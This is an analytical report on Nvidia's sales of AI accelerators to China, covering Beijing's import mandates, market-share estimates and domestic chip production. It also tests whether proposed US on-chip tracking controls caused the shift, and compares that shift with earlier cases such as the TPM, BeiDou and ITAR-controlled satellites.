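On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). US licensing was probably not the main obstacle by then, because the number of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Kessler had also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster,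 according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, although this suggests that licensing had been slow at some stage.

Beijing's change of policy explains more. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that US controls had initially blocked the H200, but by the time Trump lifted the block, Beijing was encouraging companies to use chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. Some analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200. China still did not have enough AI chips of any kind to meet demand.

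Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in the summer, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a July report in The Information. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) recounts that report and adds that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The first deliveries followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

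By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. If five companies did, they received 50,000 chips in total, while the US allowed up to a million for all ten companies. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 chips remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for the similar H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Kessler had described earlier shipments as tiny, so either the stockpile is smaller than the two people believed or much of it reached Hong Kong without appearing in Nvidia's licensed sales. On 17 November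 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China but did not explain why.

### Rationing or fear

It is unclear from the H200 alone whether Beijing rations foreign chips according to need or keeps them out because it sees them as a security risk. Reserving them for training looks like rationing, because training is where Chinese chips are the poorest substitute. But a security official might also allow foreign chips only for training. If a foreign power disabled training chips, a new model would be late, whereas disabling inference chips could cut off services that millions of people rely on.

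Two less powerful Nvidia cards offer a better comparison. In September 2025 the CAC told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. According to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), a year later the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the new RTX PRO 5500 and told some of them it intended to authorise the purchases. Kwon (2026) notes in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (roughly, "Chinese big tech wants 46 trillion won of chips, and the flood of orders troubles even Nvidia") that the two cards perform similarly.

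In the year between those two decisions, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act and the Senate included it in its defence bill. If fear of tracking had been the deciding factor, Beijing should have become stricter about Nvidia cards. But the chip shortage had increased demand for them. ByteDance alone wanted about a million because Huawei and other domestic suppliers could not meet its needs. Kwon writes that Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the 6000D in 2025 because it cost too much for what it did. Nvidia later discontinued it, and its price in China doubled.

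The comparison is weakened by the fact that different agencies made the two decisions. The CAC is responsible for security and the industry ministry for production, so the change may partly reflect which of them had more influence. Still, the most plausible reading is that what private companies may import depends largely on need and domestic supply, while security matters more in the state sector, where a secrecy agency helps certify the chips.

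The order of events offers a rough test of whether tracking proposals led Beijing to tighten its mandates. They could have done so in the second half of 2025, when the first Chip Security Act was a few months old and Beijing brought in one restriction after another even though Washington was relaxing its bans. But the mandates did not tighten steadily as tracking became more likely. In 2026, while the Act moved towards passage, Beijing let in some H200s and prepared to authorise the RTX PRO 5500, although it continued to hold back most H200s and reportedly restricted a Nvidia gaming chip in May.

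### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for years that the United States gains from keeping China's AI industry on American hardware. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended resuming H20 sales to China on the same grounds. Janet Egan of CNAS argues that selling chips to China will not keep it dependent. If Egan is right, the United States gives up little when an on-chip control costs Nvidia some Chinese sales, because those sales were not holding back China's own chip industry.

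Beijing's behaviour since 2025 is good evidence for Egan's view. CSIS cites an estimate that China has put $150 billion of public money into the chip effort it launched in 2014 and 2015. When better American chips became available, the government continued that effort and limited imports. Limited imports do little to preserve dependence on American chips. As long as Beijing keeps them close to the domestic shortfall, they help Chinese AI developers without taking customers from Chinese chipmakers. Hypothetically, if Chinese companies want 1,000 accelerators and domestic factories can make 600, Beijing can permit 400 imports and the factories will still sell everything they make. If it permitted 700, 300 domestic chips could go unsold, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next factory.

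The reply to Egan is that private companies' interests differ from the government's. A company with access to good Nvidia chips has less reason to pay engineers to rewrite its software for a Huawei chip, or to put up with a new product's faults. Free Malaysia Today reports that developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch even where Chinese chips rival some of Nvidia's. Import limits do not fully solve this problem for Beijing. If companies use H200s for training, the engineers who do the most demanding work keep using Nvidia's software, and Huawei does not get the feedback it most needs.

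Recent spending plans support the reply. Within weeks of the November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centres, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on Nvidia chips, and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. Beijing had been urging these companies to buy Chinese chips for more than a year, but they kept large Nvidia budgets until Washington threatened their access.

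The shift to domestic chips is smaller than the headline numbers. Chinese cloud companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they decide how much spending to move. Domestic factories cannot keep up with demand, and three sources expect the cloud companies' total AI investment to slow. Some of the money will therefore go to Huawei and other domestic makers, but some may not be spent on chips.

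Egan's argument and the reply are compatible if the government and companies respond to different things. Sales of American chips do not weaken Beijing's determination to replace them, but they let private companies postpone the work. A control that made American chips less attractive could shorten that delay, much as the November restriction seems to be doing. It would need to frighten companies as much as losing access does, but location verification takes nothing away from a legitimate buyer.

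### Which buyers an on-chip control could still affect

If a binding mandate already requires a buyer to use domestic chips, an on-chip control has no added effect unless Beijing would otherwise have relaxed the mandate. A new state-funded data centre, for example, is barred from installing Nvidia chips even if Congress outlaws kill switches.

Private companies that build data centres without state money are the largest group still free to choose their chips, within limits. The big internet companies need informal permission to import, but they decide how many chips to ask for. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, worth over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The prospect of the Chip Security Act did not deter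 them. But the orders overstate real demand. One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 per cent of them, and customers who expect to receive a fraction of what they request tend to request more. The card also complies with US export limits, so the Act might not cover it.

If a control did deter these companies, domestic output would not necessarily rise. If they turned down 100 of the 400 imports in the earlier example and domestic output did not change, China would have 900 accelerators instead of 1,000.

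The domestic mandates also don't cover Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A location check would have little direct effect on these companies, because confirming that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't show that its user is in Beijing. Remote attestation or an operating licence could reveal more or stop the work, but the November rule already restricts this kind of renting without either.

Buyers of smuggled chips are the most exposed to location checks. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, and servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. Buyers who pay those prices evidently do not see domestic chips as close substitutes, so location checks would not move all of them to Huawei.

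State companies that have delayed replacing foreign systems also still have some choice, as do state-funded data centres that were more than 30 per cent complete when the rule was introduced. Officials review those data centres case by case, and a credible kill switch in American chips could tip their decision towards Chinese ones.

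## Chinese market shares and production capacity

Suppliers shipped about 2.0 million AI accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and its share fell to 34 per cent. Huawei shipped 572,000, up about 86 per cent, for a share of 28 per cent. The figures come from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters obtained. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also gives shares for Alibaba's T-Head (7 per cent), Cambricon (5), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4) and Hygon (3).

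Those four and Huawei together have 47 per cent. IDC tracks 11 Chinese makers, so the other six share the remaining 19 per cent with AMD and any smaller foreign suppliers. The total Chinese share is therefore between 47 and 66 per cent, and probably above 50, since AMD had only 4 per cent in 2025.

### The market since 2022

| Period | Accelerators shipped in China | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
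|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1.09 million | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.34 million (forecast) | – | – |
| 2024 | At least 1 million | 66–70% | 27–30% |
| 2025 | About 4 million | 55% | 20% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.01 million | 34% | 28% |

The first two rows are based on IDC's *2023-2024年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (roughly, "Assessment of China's AI computing power, 2023–2024"; 2025), which forecast 1.335 million chips for 2023, up 22.5 per cent from 2022. That implies 1.09 million in 2022.

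Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the export ban (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He probably meant only the most advanced chips, because Nvidia's share of the whole market by revenue cannot have been that high. Servers with graphics processors (GPUs) accounted for 89 per cent of revenue from accelerated servers in China in 2022, according to *IDC*, Li Panpan's summary of IDC's data, and Nvidia's accelerators are all GPUs.

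Estimates for 2024 agree fairly well. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* estimates that China added at least a million chips, 70 per cent from Nvidia and 30 per cent from Huawei. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66 per cent, and IDC (2025) put Huawei's at 27 per cent. IDC also expected Huawei to reach 40 per cent by the end of 2025. According to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei chips out of about 4 million for 2025, or 20 per cent. Either the two figures measure different things or the forecast was badly wrong, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts for 2026.

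IDC's growth rates can be used to split 2025 shipments into halves. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year before, so it shipped 678,000 ÷ 0.56 = 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. Its 2025 total was 2.2 million, which leaves 0.99 million for the second half. The same method gives the other figures in this table. The figures are approximate because they combine two IDC reports, and IDC may have revised its data in between.

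| Half-year | All accelerators | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.21 million (64%) | 0.31 million (16%) |
| Second half of 2025 | 2.1 million | 0.99 million (47%) | 0.50 million (24%) |
| First half of 2026 | 2.0 million | 0.68 million (34%) | 0.57 million (28%) |

Huawei made most of its gain in the second half of 2025, when its shipments rose by more than 60 per cent. They rose by only about 13 per cent in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia was losing sales faster than before. From the first of these half-years to the second, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 310,000 and other suppliers' combined shipments rose by about 220,000, so China appears to have received slightly fewer accelerators overall. This would be expected if domestic makers could not expand fast enough to fill the gap.

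### Why the estimates disagree

Market shares depend heavily on what an analyst counts. IDC forecast that in 2023 the number of chips would rise by 22.5 per cent and revenue from AI servers by 82.5 per cent. It also expected China's total AI computing power to grow from 259.9 to 414.1 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That increase of 154 exaflops would be 47 per cent larger than the one in 2022. Buyers were moving to more expensive and more powerful chips, and a count of units does not reflect that change.

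If owners retired no old chips, dividing that added computing capacity by 1.335 million chips gives an average of about 115 trillion calculations per second per chip. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion at the same precision, so IDC's count must include many chips that are far less powerful.

Market share can vary widely depending on whether it is measured by units, revenue or computing power. Suppose a market consists of 500 American chips at $12,000 each and 500 Chinese chips at $8,000 each, and each Chinese chip is twice as fast. The American share is 50 per cent of units, 60 per cent of revenue and 33 per cent of computing power. Such a speed gap is plausible for 2025, when export rules limited the H20's speed. Tom's Hardware, citing a February 2026 study by MUFG, describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as far more capable than the H20 in raw computing and close to the H100.

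Estimates for 2026 differ much more than those for 2024:

| Estimate for 2026 | What it covers | Nvidia or foreign share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, first half | Accelerators shipped | Nvidia 34% |
| TrendForce, June forecast | AI servers | All foreign suppliers 21% |
| TrendForce, August forecast | Chinese market, with emphasis on high-end chips | All foreign suppliers about 10% |
| Bernstein forecast | AI chip market | Nvidia 8% |
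| Huang, May | Nvidia's own description | Nvidia "zero" |

The June forecast in Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, is 56 per cent for Chinese chip suppliers and 23 per cent for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. For 2025, TrendForce put the foreign share at 34 per cent, while IDC put Nvidia and AMD's combined share at 59 per cent. The figures probably differ partly because TrendForce counts AI servers while IDC counts cards, including small ones that go into ordinary machines.

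The last three rows come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The article also has a 2025 table credited to TrendForce, but its unit counts match IDC's for every company that both list, so the table is not independent confirmation. Bernstein also revised its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that the bank's estimate in December 2025 was 54 per cent, while its later estimate is 40 per cent.

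Bernstein's forecast of an 8 per cent share for Nvidia cannot be met on IDC's shipment figures. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, to roughly 4.8 million. Eight per cent of that is about 380,000, and Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by the end of June.

Huang's "zero" is harder to reconcile with IDC's figures. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia did not officially ship any new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and US officials told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) (roughly, "Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%") notes that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's total, or whether it included the advanced B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

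Smuggling alone is unlikely to account for Nvidia's total of 678,000 cards. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, or 70,000 per half-year, so smuggling would have had to grow almost tenfold. The rest probably consists of less powerful cards that US rules allow and older stock that distributors were still selling. If so, Huang and IDC could both be right, because Huang was talking about the advanced chips that Nvidia wants to sell.

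If IDC's count excludes smuggled chips, adding 70,000 of them would raise Nvidia's share of units only from 34 to 36 per cent. But if each smuggled chip had the computing power of ten cards in IDC's count, the 70,000 would equal 700,000 ordinary cards and roughly double the computing power Nvidia contributes. Unit counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how many customers Huawei has won, but a poor guide to how much of China's computing still depends on Nvidia.

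### What limits domestic output

Forecasters expect Chinese production to grow fast, but their estimates differ. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* predicts that Chinese makers will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for cloud computing in 2026, up 136 per cent from about 900,000 in 2025, with Huawei making over half. TrendForce expects growth of more than 83 per cent, which would give at least 1.65 million from the same starting point. The two firms may define "high-end" differently, but the gap of up to 470,000 chips also reflects doubt about how many chips Chinese factories can deliver.

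Fabrication is one constraint. A factory prints many processors on each silicon wafer, and a single defect can ruin one. The share that work is called the yield. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−area of the processor × defects per unit of area)

A wafer with room for 90 processors of 6 square centimetres each produces 49 working ones, a yield of 55 per cent, if there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If the defect rate doubles, the yield falls to 30 per cent and the same wafer produces 27. Defects reduce yields more for AI accelerators than for phone chips because accelerators are much larger. Real yields are higher than these figures because designers can disable damaged sections and sell the rest of the chip, but lowering the defect rate still increases output without new machines.

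Huawei and SMIC do not publish their yields, but they are improving them without the best tools. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment. Each pass takes up machine time and can introduce more defects. A shortage of lithography tools therefore limits the number of wafers SMIC can produce and lowers the yield on each. The small orders for domestic replacements in 2025 suggest that these tools are still a long way off.

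Packaging offers a partial way around the problem. In its 2023–2024 assessment, IDC observed that stacking and joining chips lets manufacturers raise performance without shrinking the transistors, and that this had become a new challenge for Chinese industry. Huawei's 910C combines two processors in one package, which makes a stronger accelerator but uses two working processors for each one. According to TrendForce, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, China's advanced factories, packaging and cooling are all maturing.

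High-bandwidth memory can hold back production even when processors are plentiful. An accelerator needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, so:

finished accelerators = the smaller of (working processors ÷ processors per accelerator) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

A company with enough processors for 1.2 million accelerators but only 6.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can finish only 800,000 accelerators if each needs eight stacks. Better processor yields or more customers would not raise that number. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, which left Chinese designers relying on stockpiles and on domestic memory makers that were new to the product.

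The MUFG study found that Huawei's 910C has less memory bandwidth than either the H100 or the H20, though not drastically less. A language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes, and a fast processor spends much of that time waiting for data. This helps explain why some Chinese companies kept buying the H20 even when Huawei's chip had more computing power.

Market shares do not reflect these limits, because they count a Huawei accelerator as Chinese even if its memory and the machines used to make it are foreign. The rise in the domestic share from 41 per cent to more than half is good evidence for the purchasing claim, that customers are buying fewer American chips, but weak evidence for the timing claim, because foreign tools and stockpiled memory could account for the whole increase.

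### Software and the training of advanced models

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese makers sell more than half of the AI chips in China, while leading developers still depend on Nvidia for frontier training.

The type of chip explains much of this. In *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (roughly, "First-half 2026 data: Nvidia's AI chip shipments to China plunge 44%"), 劉 (2026) divides IDC's total into GPUs, the type most widely used for training, and other accelerators. GPU shipments fell by 26 per cent to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators rose by nearly 80 per cent to 1.016 million, overtaking GPUs for the first time. Most of these other accelerators come from Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, and they usually serve narrower purposes such as inference. Government bodies, internet companies and telecommunications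 operators have adopted them.

Inference also makes up a growing share of AI computing in China. In its 2023–2024 assessment, IDC expected training to account for 58.7 per cent of the country's AI server workload in 2023 but 27.4 per cent in 2027. Domestic makers could therefore gain a large share of the market by supplying chips for inference, without replacing any of the Nvidia chips that train new models.

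Training is harder than inference to run on weak or unreliable chips because thousands of them have to work in step. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips and each fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A chip in the cluster then fails about every five hours, and the run has to pause or go back to its last saved point. If a developer uses 20,000 slower chips that each fail twice as often, one fails about every 75 minutes. In inference, a failed chip interrupts only the requests it was handling, and other chips can take over.

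Huawei has responded by improving whole systems, and IDC sees competition shifting towards how well many chips work together in large clusters. Huawei's Atlas SuperPod systems combine 8,192 Ascend 950 accelerators in one deployment, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware. This approach may work, but it inflates the domestic share of units. If a customer needs two Chinese chips to replace one from Nvidia, the Chinese count rises by two and the American count falls by only one.

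Software is another obstacle to replacing Nvidia chips. Nvidia's CUDA platform includes libraries of finely tuned routines for common operations, and AI code written over many years calls them directly. To move that code to an Ascend, engineers have to replace the calls, check that the model still learns properly and recover any lost speed. IDC wrote in its 2023 assessment that many Chinese chips had software built for an earlier generation of small AI models and could not meet the needs of large ones. Chinese companies have done a great deal of work since, but in August 2026 Tom's Hardware still gave dependence on CUDA as one reason why Nvidia chips keep reaching China unofficially.

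Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the chips they need are a small part of the total. If they used 200,000 of the 2 million accelerators shipped in half a year, and all 200,000 came from Nvidia, Nvidia's market share could fall to 10 per cent without any of these companies changing supplier. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and those chips do not count as shipments to China.

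### The timing test

If no exported accelerator carried a mandatory on-chip control in these years, such controls could have caused the shift only through the expectation that they would be introduced.

The premise holds for government mandates, with a small reservation. No US statute required an on-chip control in any exported chip. In January 2026 the US government attached security conditions to H200 licences, which can bind a buyer as firmly as a law, but so few H200s had reached China by mid-July that the conditions could have had almost no effect through chips in use. The premise is weaker for Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence requirement, since a suspicious buyer might not care much whether a requirement came from Nvidia or the government.

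Senator Cotton introduced the first Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the first reported Chinese reaction came in July. Nvidia's Chinese market share fell from its level before the bans to 64 per cent in the first half of 2025, almost entirely before there was a bill to anticipate. Anticipation could therefore explain little beyond the fall from 64 to 34 per cent over the following year.

If Nvidia had kept its 64 per cent share, it would have shipped about 1.28 million chips in the first half of 2026 instead of 678,000. The difference of about 600,000 is a rough ceiling on the sales Nvidia could have lost to fear of on-chip controls. This ceiling holds only if nothing else was raising Nvidia's share at the same time, and it includes sales lost because of the mandates and the American restrictions.

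The true figure is probably far lower. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) describes regulators barring the biggest Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips in September 2025, during the half-year when Nvidia's share fell most. The H200, the chip those companies most wanted, was barely available in the first half of 2026. Anticipation of tracking could even have increased sales, if buyers stocked up before it began.

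IDC's forecast suggests that demand for foreign chips had not disappeared. It expects GPU shipments to fall by 9 per cent in 2026, after a 26 per cent fall in the first half, which implies a year-on-year rise in the second half. Some of that rise could come from Chinese GPUs, and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments in November has made the forecast look optimistic. Even so, a recovery when supply returns would mean that the earlier fall came from a shortage of chips rather than from buyers' fear of them.

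The timing is even tighter for domestic production. An advanced chip spends several months in the factory, and a new production line takes years to plan, equip and ramp up. A company that read the bill in May 2025 had 13 months before the end of June 2026. In that time it could have moved existing lines from phone processors to accelerators or stockpiled memory, but it could hardly have built the factories that supplied Huawei's 572,000 chips. Any effect of the tracking proposals on new capacity would appear in later years, so the shipment data cannot rule it out.

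### What would separate the causes

Shipment data cannot show precisely how much of the remaining shift is due to bans, mandates or distrust, because all three changed within a few months and their effects overlap. Suppose a company would normally order 100 Nvidia chips. A US ban alone would cut the order by 60, a Chinese mandate alone would cut it by 70, and the two together would cut it by 80. The ban then accounts for 60 of the 80 lost chips if its effect is counted first, but only 10 if the mandate's is. Both calculations are correct, and more accurate chip counts would not show which to prefer.

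The effect of distrust is also hard to isolate because distrust can lead to mandates. If an official forbids a purchase partly out of fear that the chips could be remotely disabled, the lost sale looks like the result of industrial policy. A statistical study that controlled for the mandate would remove the effect it was meant to measure.

Orders from buyers exempt from the mandates would be much more informative than total shipments. A researcher could compare a private company's orders for chips that the Chip Security Act would cover with its orders for other chips, before and after events such as the House committee's vote on 26 March 2026. If orders for covered chips fell by 20 per cent and orders for the others by 5 per cent, the 15-point difference would be a first estimate of the anticipation effect. The data would have to include orders that Nvidia or either government turned down,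 because deliveries show only what the company was able to buy. The researcher would also have to correct for inflated orders.

If resellers in China offered H200s that were identical except for location-checking firmware, the discount on chips with the firmware would also measure how much buyers dislike the check. A 2 per cent discount would suggest mild annoyance, while a 40 per cent discount would suggest that buyers expect someone to switch the chip off.

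Testing whether lost American sales lead to more Chinese chip production would require data on Huawei's order backlog, SMIC's monthly output of accelerator wafers and the stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the backlog grew while output stayed the same, distrust of American chips would have added to Chinese suppliers' orders without increasing production. Dated investment decisions would show whether the backlog had led anyone to build new capacity. The most useful evidence would be approvals for new HBM or lithography plants whose planning documents mention tracking or remote shutdown, especially if the approvals came soon after Congress took a step toward requiring such controls and while export bans and purchasing rules were unchanged.

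## Earlier technologies that a foreign state could restrict or switch off

Chinese planners have had only 19 months to react to the Chip Security Act, but older technologies offer a longer record. Since the 1980s, governments and companies have had to decide whether to rely on American navigation signals, satellites, encryption and security chips that Washington could degrade, withhold or possibly use for spying. In each case, somebody built a substitute. Some substitutes took about four years and one took nearly four decades, and at least two depended on foreign parts.

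### A security chip in personal computers

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the closest thing to an on-chip control that most people already own. It is a small security chip in most modern PCs that stores cryptographic keys. As the computer starts, the TPM records a fingerprint of each program that loads, which allows remote attestation of the kind Nvidia sells for its accelerators. A TPM cannot locate a computer or stop it, but other software can block access to files when the fingerprints are wrong.

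An industry group founded in 2003 by AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft writes the TPM standard. Nobody has shown that the US government can command the chips, but some buyers worried about having foreign keys and encryption at the base of their computers. Leaked German government papers raised this fear in 2013 about Windows 8 machines with the newer TPM 2.0. Wolf Street's *China Bans Windows 8 From Government Computers After Leaked Warning By Germany*, a post on a financial blog, quotes their warning about "the loss of full sovereignty over the information technology". The post also calls the chip a back door for Microsoft and probably American intelligence, but does not establish that it is one.

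ECIPE's *Regulation on Commercial Encryption*, an entry in a trade think tank's database, describes a 1999 Chinese rule that requires encryption products to have a certificate from the state cryptography office. In practice the office reportedly certifies only Chinese-owned companies. The office turned its attention to TPMs in 2007, and the bibliography of O'Reilly's *Trusted Computing* lists a Chinese technical specification for trusted computing from the same year. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference presentation, explicitly lists TPMs among the products that need a certificate and adds that nobody may lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China.

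The Chinese counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), does much the same job with Chinese encryption methods. China had a standard for the module's interface by 2012, five years after the first specification. The National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) later replaced that standard. The cost was probably small, since a chip this simple does not need an advanced factory.

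The TCM gave China a working alternative, but China did not shut the TPM out completely. The Trusted Computing Group (2015), the industry body behind the TPM, lists China, but not Germany, among the countries that voted to make TPM 2.0 an international standard. Some Lenovo servers come without a built-in TPM in mainland China, but customers there can add either a TCM or a TPM, according to Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*.

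China's rule against foreign encryption was four years older than the industry group behind the TPM, so the TPM did not cause it. Beijing had shut out a broad class of foreign products, which turned out to include the TPM.

### GPS, BeiDou and Galileo

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals sent by American military satellites. Until 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a feature called Selective Availability. This added an error of 50 metres horizontally and 100 metres vertically, according to the US National Defense University Press (2022). That was accurate enough for a ship at sea but not for a missile aimed at a building. The US military could also jam the signal over a region in wartime, and foreign users could do nothing about it.

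China's alternative, BeiDou, began as a plan for two satellites. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2009) dates the proposal to 1983 and the central government's approval to 1994. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) explains the delay. Prominent scientists and military officers wanted an independent system, but some leaders saw no need to pay to replace a free service, and human spaceflight had priority for funding. A regional service opened in 2003. The upgrade to a global system of 35 satellites cost about $8 billion, and Pollpeter and colleagues calculated that the whole project would have taken 34 years by its planned completion in 2020, a date China met.

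President Bill Clinton switched off Selective Availability in 2000, and in 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature. China kept building its own satellite navigation system. By then it had the money, and its leaders wanted a commercial navigation industry as well as a military system. This suggests that designing AI accelerators without a kill switch might not remove Beijing's reason to replace them. However, the United States could still jam GPS, so it had given up only part of its power to restrict it.

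A popular story traces BeiDou to the Taiwan crisis of 1996. In Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a retired Chinese military official describes firing three missiles into the sea near Taiwan. The first hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third", and the official blamed Washington for denying access to GPS. Goward, in *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis*, uses the crisis to argue that a country without its own navigation system is not fully sovereign.

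Planners had proposed BeiDou 13 years before the crisis, and the government had approved it two years before, so the crisis cannot have started the program. The evidence for the GPS failure is also thin. It comes from one unnamed person, and China could have lost track of a missile because its own tracking equipment failed. Chan's article also wrongly attributes the crisis to Taiwanese president Lee Teng-hui's call for "state-to-state" relations, which Lee did not make until 1999. Still, Chan links the humiliation to BeiDou-2, the larger system that China built later, and a military embarrassment could well have helped that system's supporters get funding.

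Most Chinese users kept using GPS after China built its own system, BeiDou. Pollpeter and colleagues report that GPS still had 95 per cent of the Chinese receiver market in 2010, seven years after BeiDou's regional service opened. In 2012 BeiDou had 120,000 users, though it could serve 800,000. Chinese receivers cost more than imported ones and performed worse. Even Chinese border patrols seem to have used GPS when they needed a precise position. Banks and power companies relied on GPS too.

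China also relied on foreign parts for some of the satellites. A navigation satellite needs an extremely accurate atomic clock, because a timing error of a millionth of a second shifts the distance measurement by 300 metres. The first BeiDou-2 satellite reportedly carried only Chinese clocks and had timing problems. Later ones carried Swiss clocks as backups. BeiDou freed China from a US-controlled service well before China could reliably make every part of the replacement.

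The EU built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, even though most of its member states were American allies. It approved the project in 2002, launched the first test satellite in 2005 and opened initial services in 2016. It budgeted about €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system between 2007 and 2020. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, which suggests it was willing to depend partly on a different foreign power before it committed fully to its own global system, BeiDou. Both BeiDou and Galileo succeeded technically, but neither replaced GPS. Modern phones can use all three systems at once, so people can adopt a new one without giving up GPS.

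### Satellites without American parts

In March 1999, the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commercial Communications Satellites and Hot Section Technology*). This put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Congress had ordered the change after American companies allegedly helped China work out why two of its rockets had failed. ITAR had also covered these satellites from 1976 until 1996, according to John Hoffner's CSIS commentary *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020).

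Under ITAR, Washington could refuse or delay the licences a manufacturer needed to export a satellite, discuss technical details with the customer or investigate a fault, but it gained no control over the satellite after delivery. A US defence official also had to attend meetings with foreign customers, though close allies could be exempted (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, 2008).

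Customers outside China feared delay much more than refusal. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a compulsory survey of American space companies, found that the government denied fewer than 1 per cent of ITAR applications from 2003 to 2006. Companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because approvals took so long. The companies estimated these losses themselves and had an interest in looser rules. Location verification could similarly reduce sales through paperwork, even if it never stopped a chip.

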